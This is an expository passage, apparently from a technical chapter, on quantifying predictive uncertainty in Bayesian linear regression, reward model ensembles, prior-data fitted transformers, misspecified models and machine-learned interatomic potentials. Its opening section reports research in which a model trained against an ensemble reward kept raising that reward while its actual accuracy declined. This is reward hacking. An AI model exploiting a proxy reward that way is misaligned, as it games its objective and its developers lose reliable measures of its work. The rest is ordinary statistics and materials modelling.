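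An error shared by every model cannbe detected from the scores alone. If the true quality of a response were one unit lower and every model's error one unit higher, all the scores would be the same. Detecting the error requires outside information about quality, such as a person's judgement or a program that checks an answer. The weight variance from the last layer has the same limitation, because sets of weights drawn from the posterior form an ensemble whose members share all the earlier layers, and therefore any mistakes in the features.

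Afrin and Shihab also bound the effect of choosing the best of K responses. If the models' average error for a prompt is zero and the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the chosen response's score is too high by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's error. For the ensemble of five, the bound is 1.7 with 10 responses and 2.9 with 1,000. The bound grows slowly with K, but it holds only if the same limit on the size of the errors applies throughout the search. Reinforcement learning changes the kinds of response that the model produces, so errors that were rare at first can become common.

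In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems, using the average judgement of an ensemble of four models as its reward. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles of unbiased reward models approach the best achievable result as they grow. But developers often train all the members from the same base model, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

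A penalty can still help considerably when the exploitable responses look unusual. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features for ordinary answers to school mathematics problems. The prediction error is larger for unusual answers, so they subtracted it from the reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the highest-scoring of 512 responses is chosen. The last two columns cover harder mathematics and varied reasoning tasks, neither of which the small network had trained on.

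| Selection rule | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Varied reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Highest reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Lowest penalty, ignoring the reward | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

Subtracting the penalty improved the results on all three sets. But choosing the most ordinary response without using the reward did almost as well on school mathematics and better on the other two. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding unusual responses, and this reward model added little useful information about the more ordinary ones.

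More preference data also helps, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable improvement in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is now the KL divergence that training allows. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Their theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. In a correct linear model, by contrast, a modest number of comparisons could determine all the differences in reward. If the formula continues to hold, doubling the achievable improvement requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

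## Transformers trained to output predictive distributions

The reward models and potentials in the last two sections apply the variance formula to features a network has already learned. Another approach is to train a network to output the predictive distribution itself. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) calls such a network a prior-data fitted network. It takes a dataset and a new input x, and returns a distribution for the target at x in a single pass, without fitting anything to that dataset.

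The network is a transformer, the type used in most language models. It represents each observation as a list of numbers, called a token. It then updates the tokens through attention, which adds to each token a weighted sum of information from the others. The best-known prior-data fitted network, TabPFN, makes predictions for tables of data. Researchers can compute the exact predictive distribution for linear and Gaussian process regression, so they can check whether a trained network gives the right variance away from the data.

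### The training loss

Each training example starts with a function drawn from the prior. The researcher generates noisy observations of it, hides the target y at one input x, and gives the network the remaining data D. If q is the distribution that the network returns, the loss is the average of

−log q(y | x, D).

To see what minimises this, fix D and x. Many functions from the prior could have produced D, and across all of them y follows the exact posterior predictive distribution p. The average loss for this D and x is therefore

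−∫ p log q dy = −∫ p log p dy + ∫ p log(p/q) dy.

The network cannot affect the first term on the right. The second is the KL divergence between p and q, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. A sufficiently flexible network therefore minimizes the loss by returning the exact predictive distribution, although nobody has to calculate that distribution during training.

This argument covers only datasets and inputs that occur in training, because the network's output elsewhere has no effect on the loss. A query can be far from the examples in its own dataset, as x = 10 was from the five measurements between −2 and 2. The exact formula gives the correct variance there, and a network can learn it if training included many such queries. A whole dataset can also be unlike those used in training, perhaps because its slope is much steeper or its noise is larger. The exact formula's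 variance does not reflect this difference, because the formula takes the prior and σ² as given.

The output format can also limit the predictive variance. Müller and colleagues divided the range of y into bins and had the network output a probability for each. If the bins cover a limited range, the variance cannot keep growing with distance from the training data. Suppose a network is trained on the straight-line model with inputs between −2 and 2, and its bins run from −22 to 22, which covers 99.8% of observations even at x = 2. The exact predictive standard deviation at x = 100 is 31.5, but no distribution between −22 and 22 has a standard deviation above 22. For targets without a fixed range, Müller and colleagues replaced the outermost bins with Gaussian tails.

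They tested the method on a Gaussian process with inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Given two observations, the network produced means and intervals almost identical to the exact ones across this range. Every query came from the same range as the training inputs, so the test did not measure the network's accuracy outside that range.

### Attention as an equation solver

Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, showed how attention layers could calculate the exact answer. In the notation of the earlier sections, the predictive mean is cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, and the data reduce the variance of the function at x by cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c. Both have the form

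cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹v,

with v = y for the mean and v = c for the reduction in variance. A method that Lewis Fry Richardson published in 1911 computes such expressions without inverting a matrix. It starts with an estimate u of zero at every input and repeatedly applies

new u(x) = (1 − ησ²)u(x) + η Σᵢ k(xᵢ, x)(vᵢ − u(xᵢ)),

where η is a step size. The sum adds up the current errors at the examples, each weighted by the covariance between that example and x. Attention computes sums of this form, with weights that depend on how two tokens are related. In the construction, the first layer writes the covariances c into the tokens. Each later layer then performs one step of the method for the mean and one for the variance reduction, side by side. A small network at the end converts the mean and variance into bin probabilities.

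Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of K + σ²I with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. If η is below 1/λ for the largest eigenvalue, all these factors lie between 0 and 1. Let ρ be the largest factor, which belongs to the smallest eigenvalue. After L steps, the error is at most a constant times

ρᴸ ≤ exp(−(1 − ρ)L),

so it shrinks exponentially with depth.

### The linear case

For Bayesian linear regression, K = ΦS₀Φᵀ and c = ΦS₀φ(x). By the formula in the first section, the solver with v = c then converges to the prior variance minus the weight variance, as it should. To check the mean as well, multiply S₀Φᵀ by the posterior precision:

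S_N⁻¹S₀Φᵀ = Φᵀ + ΦᵀΦS₀Φᵀ/σ² = Φᵀ(K + σ²I)/σ².

Multiplying by S_N on the left and (K + σ²I)⁻¹ on the right gives

S₀Φᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ = S_NΦᵀ/σ².

With v = y, the solver therefore converges to φ(x)ᵀS_NΦᵀy/σ², which is φ(x)ᵀm_N.

For the line through five points, the relevant eigenvalues are 51 for the intercept and 101 for the slope. The table shows the weight variance the solver would give with η = 0.005.

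| Steps | x = 0 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 4 | 3.22 | 72.6 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 14.6 |
| 16 | 0.28 | 10.2 |
| Exact | 0.20 | 10.1 |

The solver starts from the prior variance and reduces it at each step. With a step size this small, stopping early always leaves the variance too large, which is safer than leaving it too small.

The construction proves that suitable weights exist. Kang and colleagues point out that it does not prove training will find them.

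### The effect of depth

Kang and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 32 attention layers and 16 to 256 bins to see what they would learn. They fixed the final conversion from mean and variance to bin probabilities and kept the construction's pattern of zero weights. The test therefore shows how well attention layers of this kind learn the calculation, but an ordinary transformer might learn a different one.

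The linear regression task had five inputs and 128 to 512 observations, and the Gaussian process task had two inputs and 64 to 128 observations. The noise variance was 0.2. The error was the total variation distance between the network's distribution and the exact one, which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On both tasks the error fell steadily with more layers and more bins. It fell with depth roughly as a power law, which is slower than the exponential rate in the theorem. This may be because each dataset has its own rate, and the datasets with the slowest rates dominate the average.

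### Datasets larger than those in training

The second version of TabPFN was trained on datasets of up to 2,048 observations but remains competitive with 10,000. Dataset size may matter because the solver converges only if its step size η is less than 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of observations, so a step size that suits small datasets can fail on large ones.

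In the straight-line example, taking five measurements at each input instead of one raises the slope's eigenvalue from 101 to 501. With η = 0.005, each step then multiplies the slope's error by −1.5. After 16 steps, the calculated variance at x = 10 would be nearly 700 times its prior value.

Standard attention avoids this by normalising the weights to sum to one. Kang and colleagues proved that a similar normalisation makes the limit on η independent of the number of observations, for covariance functions that are always positive. They then trained 32-layer networks on Gaussian process data with 64 to 128 observations and tested them with 40 to 200. Outside the training range, the error rose sharply without normalisation but stayed stable with it.

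Larger datasets still need more layers, because the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue also grows. The next table shows how often 90% intervals contained the target in a Gaussian process task with 16 inputs. The networks were trained on at most 256 observations.

| Layers | 256 observations | 1,024 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.0% | 84.8% |
| 16 | 90.1% | 87.7% |
| 32 | 90.5% | 89.7% |

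Each figure comes from 4,096 test cases, so differences of half a percentage point could be chance, but the 8-layer network's shortfall at 1,024 observations is too large to be chance. Its intervals were too narrow for its errors, whereas the unfinished solver in the straight-line example gave variances that were too large. A trained network with too few layers can therefore understate its uncertainty.

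### Queries far from the examples

Kang and colleagues also compared a network with an exact Gaussian process at predicting house prices per square foot from longitude and latitude in Sacramento and nearby Elk Grove. They fitted the Gaussian process to the data, trained a 32-layer network on synthetic data from the fitted prior, and then gave the network the real sales. Across a grid of 10,000 locations, the network's mean and its 5% and 95% quantiles closely followed those of the Gaussian process, except in regions with no nearby observations.

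The weight variance matters most in these regions. Elsewhere noise dominates, so the comparison is fairly easy. In units of the standard deviation of prices, the fitted noise standard deviation is 0.84, and the exact predictive standard deviation rises only to 1.07 far from all sales. A network that ignored the weight variance would therefore underestimate the predictive standard deviation by at most about 22%.

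Normalisation is one possible cause of the mismatch. At a query, the normalised solver multiplies its current estimate by 1 − ησ²/s, where s is the sum of the covariances between the query and the examples. Far from every example, s is close to zero, so this factor falls below −1 and the estimate grows in magnitude from layer to layer. This doesn't happen at the examples, because each example's sum includes its own variance. The trained network may not work this way, but the normalisation that helps with large datasets could make distant queries harder.

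General-purpose language models can also do regression from examples in a prompt, although nobody trained them on a known prior. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of these models' predictive variance more examples could remove. The method samples the model's answer at an extra input near the query, adds it to the prompt as if it were an observation, and measures how far the variance at the query falls on average.

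In exact Bayesian linear regression, this drop is never more than the weight variance. If the extra input is the query itself and v is the weight variance there, the drop is v²/(v + σ²). For the line through five points, the drop is 9.2 at x = 10, where the weight variance is 10.1, but only 0.03 at x = 0, where the weight variance is 0.20. The method is therefore most accurate, in relative terms, where the weight variance is large.

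When Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight language model, was given 15 examples from a straight line, the estimate was lowest near the examples and increased with distance from them, while the estimated noise hardly changed. This is the right pattern, though Jayasekera and colleagues did not test the exact size of the increase. The results were less consistent when they used the estimate to detect questions from a different dataset than the examples in the prompt. The detection score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 across six pairs of datasets and was below 0.5 for three of them.

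### Datasets unlike those in training

Kang and colleagues also tested the networks on data from a different distribution than the training data, drawing inputs uniformly from within one standard deviation of the training mean instead of from the full Gaussian. Most of the deeper networks trained on up to 512 observations still did about as well as the exact model. But this change moves the inputs closer to the centre, so it doesn't test extrapolation.

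Huang, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *From predictions to confidence intervals*, varied the range of the inputs and the typical size of the weights. Their transformer predicted only a single value for each target, and they used conformal prediction to build intervals around it. This method tries many candidate values for the unknown target, adding each in turn to the dataset and predicting all the observations again. It keeps the candidates whose prediction error is not unusually large compared with the errors on the other observations. Ridge regression normally has to be refitted for each candidate, whereas the transformer needs only a forward pass.

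When the data matched the training distribution, the coverage of the 90% intervals approached 90% as the number of examples grew, as it did for intervals from exact ridge regression. With a different input range or weight size, coverage stayed close to 90%, but the transformer's results differed more from the exact ones. Coverage alone did not reveal this because conformal prediction guarantees coverage for any predictor that treats all observations alike, even a poor one. The guarantee is an average over queries drawn from the same distribution as the examples, so it doesn't apply to a single distant query.

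A network that returns the exact answer for its training prior can still be badly wrong on an unfamiliar dataset. Suppose every training line passes through the origin with a slope of either 1 or −1, and the network receives five points at x = −2 to 2 that lie on a line through the origin with slope 0.4. With noise variance 1, the exact posterior gives slope 1 a probability of 99.97%. At x = 10, the predicted mean is 9.99 and uncertainty about the slope contributes a standard deviation of only 0.37, but the true value is 4. Better training on the same prior would not reduce this error, because the network already computes the exact posterior.

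Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, developed a way to find out which prior a trained transformer has learned. They give it a prompt, draw a random new input, sample a target from the transformer's predictive distribution, and add the pair to the prompt. They repeat this many times, then fit a line to the whole sequence by least squares. The fitted weights are one draw from the transformer's implicit posterior. Starting from an empty prompt gives a draw from its prior instead. This method is more informative than comparing mean predictions, because very different posteriors can have the same mean.

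In one study, transformers were trained on linear regression tasks with eight inputs, using a fixed set of weight vectors drawn from a Gaussian. When the set had eight vectors, the recovered prior was concentrated near those eight. With larger sets, the recovered posterior moved towards the posterior under the full Gaussian prior. With 32 vectors, it first approached that posterior, then moved back towards the posterior for the 32 training vectors as training continued. Longer training can therefore make a transformer less suited to tasks with weight vectors outside the training set.

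The transformer trained on eight weight vectors gave a nearly correct posterior for prompts generated from one of them. For prompts generated from other weights, its posterior matched neither the exact posterior under the eight-vector prior nor the one under the Gaussian prior. Aswadi and colleagues leave open whether the transformer may not follow either prior on unfamiliar data or the sampling method may be unreliable there, since it assumes that the order of the generated observations eventually stops mattering.

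## Fitting a line to a curve: when the model is wrong

The network at the end of the last section computed the exact posterior but was still far off, because its prior left out the true slope. Bayesian linear regression fails in the same way under misspecification, when the model excludes the true function or noise. The variance formula is still exact for the model, but it no longer describes the actual errors.

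Suppose the true function is x². Someone measures it at 100 inputs spaced evenly from −1 to 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and fits a straight line using the correct noise variance and a nearly flat prior. Because the inputs are symmetric about zero, the fitted line is nearly horizontal, at a height close to 0.34, the average of x² over the inputs.

| x | True value | Predicted mean | Predictive standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
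|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.102 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.113 | 77 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.199 | 501 |

The predictive variance grows away from the data, but at x = 3 the standard deviation is only 12% larger than at x = 0, so the increase barely indicates the error. Further out, the standard deviation grows in proportion to x and the error in proportion to x². Even at x = 0, in the middle of the data, the true value is more than three standard deviations from the prediction.

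More data make the mismatch between the standard deviation and the error worse. With 10,000 measurements over the same range, the standard deviation of the line's height at x = 3 falls from 0.052 to 0.005, while the error stays at 8.7. The posterior concentrates on the line with the smallest average squared error, and the weight variance measures how precisely the data determine that line. The large residuals do not enter the calculation of this variance.

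### The best line depends on the inputs

If the inputs had run from 0 to 2, the best line would have been 2x − 2/3, which predicts 5.3 at x = 3. If two analysts each took 100 measurements, one from each range, their predictions at x = 3 would differ by about 5, yet both would report a standard deviation of about 0.11. The choice of inputs affects how precisely the data determine the weights and, when the model is wrong, also what those weights are.

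Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, separate these effects. Let w* be the weights of the best linear model over the whole population of inputs, and let δ be the column of differences between the true function and that model at the training inputs. The targets are then Φw* + δ + ε, where ε is the column of noise, and under a flat prior the predicted mean is

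φ(x)ᵀw* + φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀε + φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀδ.

If the experimenter fixes the inputs, only ε changes when the experiment is repeated, and the variance of the prediction is the usual weight variance. If the inputs are a random sample, Φ and δ change as well, so the last term adds variance. In a correct model δ is zero, so this extra variance disappears.

When the line is fitted to the curve using 100 inputs drawn at random from −1 to 1, noise contributes about 0.003 to the variance of the line's height at x = 3, and misspecification contributes about 0.039. The height therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.20 between samples, almost four times what the formula gives. Even this larger standard deviation doesn't include the distance between the best line and the curve at x = 3, which is 43 times as large.

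The data can supply an estimate of the larger variance. The jackknife leaves out each observation in turn and adds up the squared changes in the prediction. For least squares this needs no refitting:

Σₙ (φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(xₙ))² (eₙ/(1 − hₙ))²,

where eₙ is the residual of observation n and hₙ its leverage. Replacing the second squared factor by σ² in every term gives back the weight variance. So the jackknife differs from the standard formula only in letting each observation contribute its own error instead of a common value.

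Nodet and George applied both estimates to neural networks by using the gradient of the output with respect to the weights as the feature vector. In one test on handwritten digits, they gave random labels to one group of training images and removed another group. The ratio of the two variances identified test images from the mislabelled group with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. For the missing group, the two variances scored about the same (0.80 and 0.79), since both rise where data are scarce.

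The residuals also helped when the researchers used only last-layer features. At detecting the images that one classifier got wrong, the constant-noise variance scored 0.67 and the jackknife scored 0.82. For a second classifier, the score rose only from 0.68 to 0.71.

### A known noise variance

The assumption that σ² is known can fail in three ways, the simplest being that the stated value is wrong. Under a flat prior, S_N equals σ²(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, so the predictive variance is proportional to σ². If the true noise standard deviation is twice the stated one, every band is half as wide as it should be, and a 95% interval contains a new observation only 67% of the time. With an informative prior, the proportionality is only approximate, because directions that the data hardly determine keep their prior variance regardless of σ².

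If σ² is unknown, the analyst can give it a prior as well. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, set out the standard choice. Given σ², the weights have prior covariance σ²V₀, and σ² itself has a density proportional to

(σ²)^(−a−1) exp(−b/σ²).

After N observations, a has increased by N/2, and b by half the penalised sum of squared errors at the fitted weights. Write c for 1 + φ(x)ᵀ(V₀⁻¹ + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x), and d for the difference between a possible new target y and its predicted mean. For a given σ², the target has variance cσ². Averaging its density over σ² gives

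∫ (σ²)^(−1/2) exp(−d²/(2cσ²)) (σ²)^(−a−1) exp(−b/σ²) dσ² ∝ (b + d²/(2c))^(−a−1/2).

This is a Student-t distribution with 2a degrees of freedom and squared scale cb/a. Its tails are heavier than a Gaussian's, which matters when there are few observations. The intervals for five points with an estimated σ² are wider because they come from this distribution.

Because b includes the squared errors, the predictive variance now increases when the fit is bad. For the line fitted to the curve, the estimated noise standard deviation is 0.32 instead of 0.1. The true value is about one standard deviation from the prediction at x = 0, but 24 at x = 3. The misfit has widened the band by the same factor everywhere, although the error at x = 3 is 25 times the error at x = 0.

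The same thing happens with the interatomic potentials of van der Oord and colleagues, where σ² mostly represents the misfit. The formula treats this misfit as independent between observations, which would make it average out. But in the example, the misfit is negative throughout the middle of the range and positive at both ends, and repeating a measurement would reproduce it.

The third problem is noise that varies with the input. If its variance σ²(x) is a known function, the theory needs only a small change. Each observation adds φ(xₙ)φ(xₙ)ᵀ/σ²(xₙ) to the posterior precision, and a new observation at x has noise variance σ²(x). Using one average variance instead makes predictive intervals too wide where the noise is low and too narrow where it is high. Suppose the noise standard deviation is 0.1 at half of the inputs and 0.3 at the other half. With plenty of data, a 95% interval based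 on the average variance contains nearly every new observation at the low-noise inputs but only 86% at the high-noise ones.

The weight variance can also be wrong. For a straight line with inputs spread evenly around zero and a noise variance proportional to x², the least-squares slope has 1.8 times the variance that the constant-noise formula gives, because the noisiest observations influence the slope most. The jackknife corrects this automatically.

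### When half the observations are exact

Varying noise can also make the predicted mean badly wrong. In the simplest experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen, each observation depends on a fair coin toss. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is Gaussian noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The model can represent the true function, which is zero everywhere, and half of the observations lie exactly on it.

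In one experiment, a Bayesian model averaged over polynomials of every degree up to 50, each with a prior on its weights and noise variance. With 100 observations, the posterior mean was a wiggly curve that overfitted the noise, although less severely than least squares. When the exact points were removed, the same method did very well.

The main experiments used independent Gaussian inputs instead of powers of x, and only the first four affected the target. When the noise was constant, standard Bayesian averaging worked very well with either 50 or 100 candidate inputs. When half the points were exact, it favoured models with far too many inputs and underestimated its own squared error. It recovered with enough data, but needed far more with 100 candidates than with 50.

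This happens because Bayes' rule favors models that assign high predictive density to the data. At x = 0, every positive power of x vanishes, so polynomials with the same intercept agree there but differ elsewhere. A posterior spread over many wiggly curves therefore has a small predictive variance at zero and a larger one away from it. This resembles the actual noise more closely than any single curve with constant noise can, so averaging over the curves raises the predictive density even though it makes the predicted mean worse.

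Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With known σ², the tempered posterior has

S_N⁻¹ = S₀⁻¹ + ηΦᵀΦ/σ²,

so each observation counts as η of an observation. In the polynomial example their method chose η of about 0.4, which makes 100 observations count as 40.

Choosing η by maximising the marginal likelihood does not work, because it rewards the same spread-out posterior and tends to pick a value near 1. Their alternative, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order. For each candidate η, it predicts the next target from the earlier ones and adds up a loss, which for known σ² is, apart from a constant,

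((y − φ(x)ᵀm)² + φ(x)ᵀSφ(x)) / (2σ²),

where m and S are the mean and covariance of the tempered posterior so far. It then chooses the η with the smallest total. Here weight variance always counts against a posterior, whereas in the usual score it can excuse a large error. SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was right and far better when it was wrong.

The authors call their wrong-model experiment "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this. Tempering also cannot make a straight line fit a curve. To bring the true value at x = 3 within two standard deviations of the line, η would have to be about 0.00015, and all 100 observations together would then count for less than a fiftieth of one observation.

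### Checking residuals and adding features

The residuals would quickly show that a straight line is the wrong model. If the model were right, the sum of squared residuals divided by σ² would be about 98, with a standard deviation of 14. Here it is about 1,020, and a plot of the residuals against x would show the curve.

A weaker curve can go undetected and still make an extrapolation badly wrong. If the true function were 0.05x², a 5% significance test for a missing x² term would detect it only about a third of the time. The line's error at x = 3 would be 0.43, almost four predictive standard deviations.

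Adding x² as a feature solves the original problem. The typical error of the predicted mean at x = 3 falls from 8.7 to 0.29, while the predictive standard deviation rises from 0.11 to 0.31. But this accuracy depends on the function remaining quadratic beyond the last measurement. If it levelled off at 1 instead, the prediction at x = 3 would be wrong by 8, or 26 standard deviations, and we could not detect the error from the residuals.

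Richer features also take more computing time, and in the coin-toss experiment they made the predictions worse because the noise model was wrong. Modellers often keep a simple model they know is imperfect, and they then need a variance that accounts for the imperfection.

### Weights that fit each point exactly

The problem is worst when the measurements are most precise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.001, the line's error at x = 0 would be about 340 standard deviations instead of 3.4. Swinburne and Perez study this case in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (2024), where a simple model approximates an almost deterministic simulation and has far more training data than weights. As data accumulate, the standard posterior shrinks to a single set of weights, while the model's errors stay the same size.

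One way to judge a distribution over weights is by the average negative log density it gives the true outputs. As the noise variance tends to zero, this score grows in proportion to one over the variance unless, for every training point, the distribution includes some weights that fit that point exactly. No single set of weights can fit them all, so to keep the score bounded, the distribution must keep a nonzero width however much data there is.

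Their method, POPS (short for pointwise optimal parameter sets), constructs such a distribution in four steps:

1. Fit the model to all the data by least squares, with a ridge penalty if necessary.
2. For each training point, find the weights that reproduce its target exactly while increasing the total loss as little as possible.
3. Rotate the resulting cloud of weights to its principal directions and draw the smallest box around it.
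4. Sample weights uniformly from the box, and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty.

The second step uses the same calculation as the rigidity of a prediction, in the section on interatomic potentials. With A for the inverse of the (penalised) matrix ΦᵀΦ, the new weights are

ŵ + Aφ(xₙ) eₙ/hₙ,

where hₙ = φ(xₙ)ᵀAφ(xₙ). Multiplying by φ(xₙ)ᵀ confirms that the prediction at xₙ changes by exactly eₙ, the residual.

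If we ignore the noise in the data, the point at x = 1 gives the line 0.5 + 0.5x, and the point at x = −1 gives 0.5 − 0.5x. The points nearest x = 0 give a line close to zero everywhere. The box therefore contains intercepts from about 0 to 0.5 and slopes from about −0.5 to 0.5. Between x = −1 and x = 1, the lines in the box enclose the whole curve, but the curve rises above all of them as soon as x passes 1. At x = 3, the lines' heights range from −1.5 to 2. This range is much wider than the standard band but still far below the curve's height of 9.

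Swinburne and Perez acknowledge this limit. Their method assumes that nobody uses the model for strong extrapolation. They found that it usually overestimates the uncertainty where data are sparse, but they still recommend using a separate measure of extrapolation alongside it.

POPS did well in their tests within the range of the data. When they fitted a quadratic to a sine curve, the three-standard-deviation band from Bayesian ridge regression missed much of the curve, whereas the POPS band enclosed it. They also fitted a potential for tungsten with 1,596 weights to up to 129,853 energies and force components. The share of test values outside the range of the sampled predictions fell from 2% to 0.2% as the training set grew. The average error POPS predicted was only 23% above the actual one, so the low share wasn't merely the result of an enormous range. For an alloy of four metals, POPS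 slightly underestimated the largest errors.

### From energies to material properties

Repeating a simulation with each sampled set of weights shows how uncertain its results are, as with the committees of potentials described earlier. Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues did this for tungsten with 500 potentials drawn from the box (*Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, 2025). On test configurations, 2.1% of the energies and 3.3% of the forces fell outside the range of the 500 predictions.

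They then calculated properties that were not in the training data and compared them with DFT. The table gives the average ratio of the error to the standard deviation across the ensemble. This average would be 0.8 if the errors were Gaussian and of the predicted size.

| Property | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Energies of 12 crystal structures relative to the usual one | 1.21 |
| Volumes of the same structures | 0.52 |
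| Resistance to compression | 0.89 |
| Energy of an extra atom in the crystal | 0.99 |
| Surface energies | 0.24 |

The ensemble's range contained the DFT value in every case, but for surfaces the standard deviation was about four times the typical error, so the bounds were not very informative. The researchers also made the training configurations as varied as possible, which makes strong extrapolation less likely.

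They tried the method on MACE-MPA-0, a universal neural-network potential, by fitting a correction that is linear in its 256 features per atom. Only 1% of the test energies fell outside the bounds. *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applied POPS to the linear output weights of another MACE model and found the resulting ensemble too conservative.

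### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction, which the last section applied to a transformer, does not assume that the model is right. In its simpler split form, the analyst sets aside some observations, fits the model to the rest, and scores each one set aside, using a measure such as its absolute error. With 99 scores, a 90% interval extends on either side of each new prediction by the 90th smallest score. If the new observation comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest 90 with probability 90%.

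For the line fitted to the curve, again leaving out the noise, the interval is about 0.34 ± 0.47. It contains the curve for x between −0.9 and 0.9 and misses it closer to the ends. Coverage averages 90% over the inputs but is zero at x = 1.

At x = 3, outside the range of inputs the guarantee covers, the interval is the same but the true value is 9. Dividing each error by the predictive standard deviation before ranking would widen the interval with distance, but by only 12% at x = 3. The conformal scale factor, like any single scale factor, corrects only the overall size of the band.

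### Three methods on silicon

*Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (Kermode, 2026) compares these approaches for silicon, using one potential with 223 weights and another with 5,476. The first method multiplies the standard posterior's standard deviations by a single conformal factor. The second is POPS. The third is the jackknife, leaving out a whole configuration at a time because the errors in its energies and forces are related. This method also multiplies its uncertainty estimates by a single factor fitted to held-out data.

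The table shows how many of 20 material properties fell inside their 95% intervals. It also shows how often 90% regions contained the force on an atom in cracks and dislocations (line defects in the crystal), after Kermode refitted the potentials without any such structures.

| Method | Properties, small model | Properties, large model | Forces, small model | Forces, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
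| Posterior with one factor | 15 | 12 | 58% | 46% |
| POPS | 15 | 17 | 89% | 59% |
| Jackknife with one factor | 17 | 15 | 76% | 91% |

The scaled posterior did worst overall because its relative widths still come from a formula that ignores the residuals. POPS and the jackknife did about equally well on the properties, and small differences may be due to chance because there were only 20 properties. The width of the POPS box was sensitive to technical choices. Changing the ridge penalty altered one measure of its spread by a factor of about 60. Training values with very low leverage can also require huge changes in the weights, so the standard software leaves out the half with the lowest leverage.

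With a conformal factor chosen for forces, the jackknife covered 86% (small model) and 93% (large model) of the atoms in the structures left out of training. The small model covered only 77% at dislocations. Kermode also tried a factor that varied with the atom's surroundings. This made coverage more even on familiar structures, but reduced the large model's coverage on unfamiliar ones from 93% to 87%. Atoms near a crack or dislocation can resemble well-predicted atoms in the training data and still have larger errors.

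The larger model's property intervals were about four times narrower than the smaller one's, consistent with its smaller errors. But all the methods failed on the energy needed to insert an extra atom into the crystal. Every training configuration with such a defect came from a hot simulation, whereas the property concerns atoms at rest. The configurations shared a bias, so leaving out any one of them barely changed the fit.

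Kermode estimated the bias for defects from the residuals by plotting the energy errors of the hot configurations against the strength of their thermal motion and extrapolating to zero motion. For the large model, this predicted that the energy would be 0.38 eV too low, and the actual errors for three positions of the extra atom were 0.37, 0.41 and 0.60 eV. Adding the estimated biases to the variance raised the jackknife's coverage from 17 to 20 properties for the small model and from 15 to 18 for the large one. Kermode devised this correction after seeing which properties the intervals had missed, so its success is weaker evidence than the rest of the comparison. Including relaxed defects in the training data would make the correction unnecessary.
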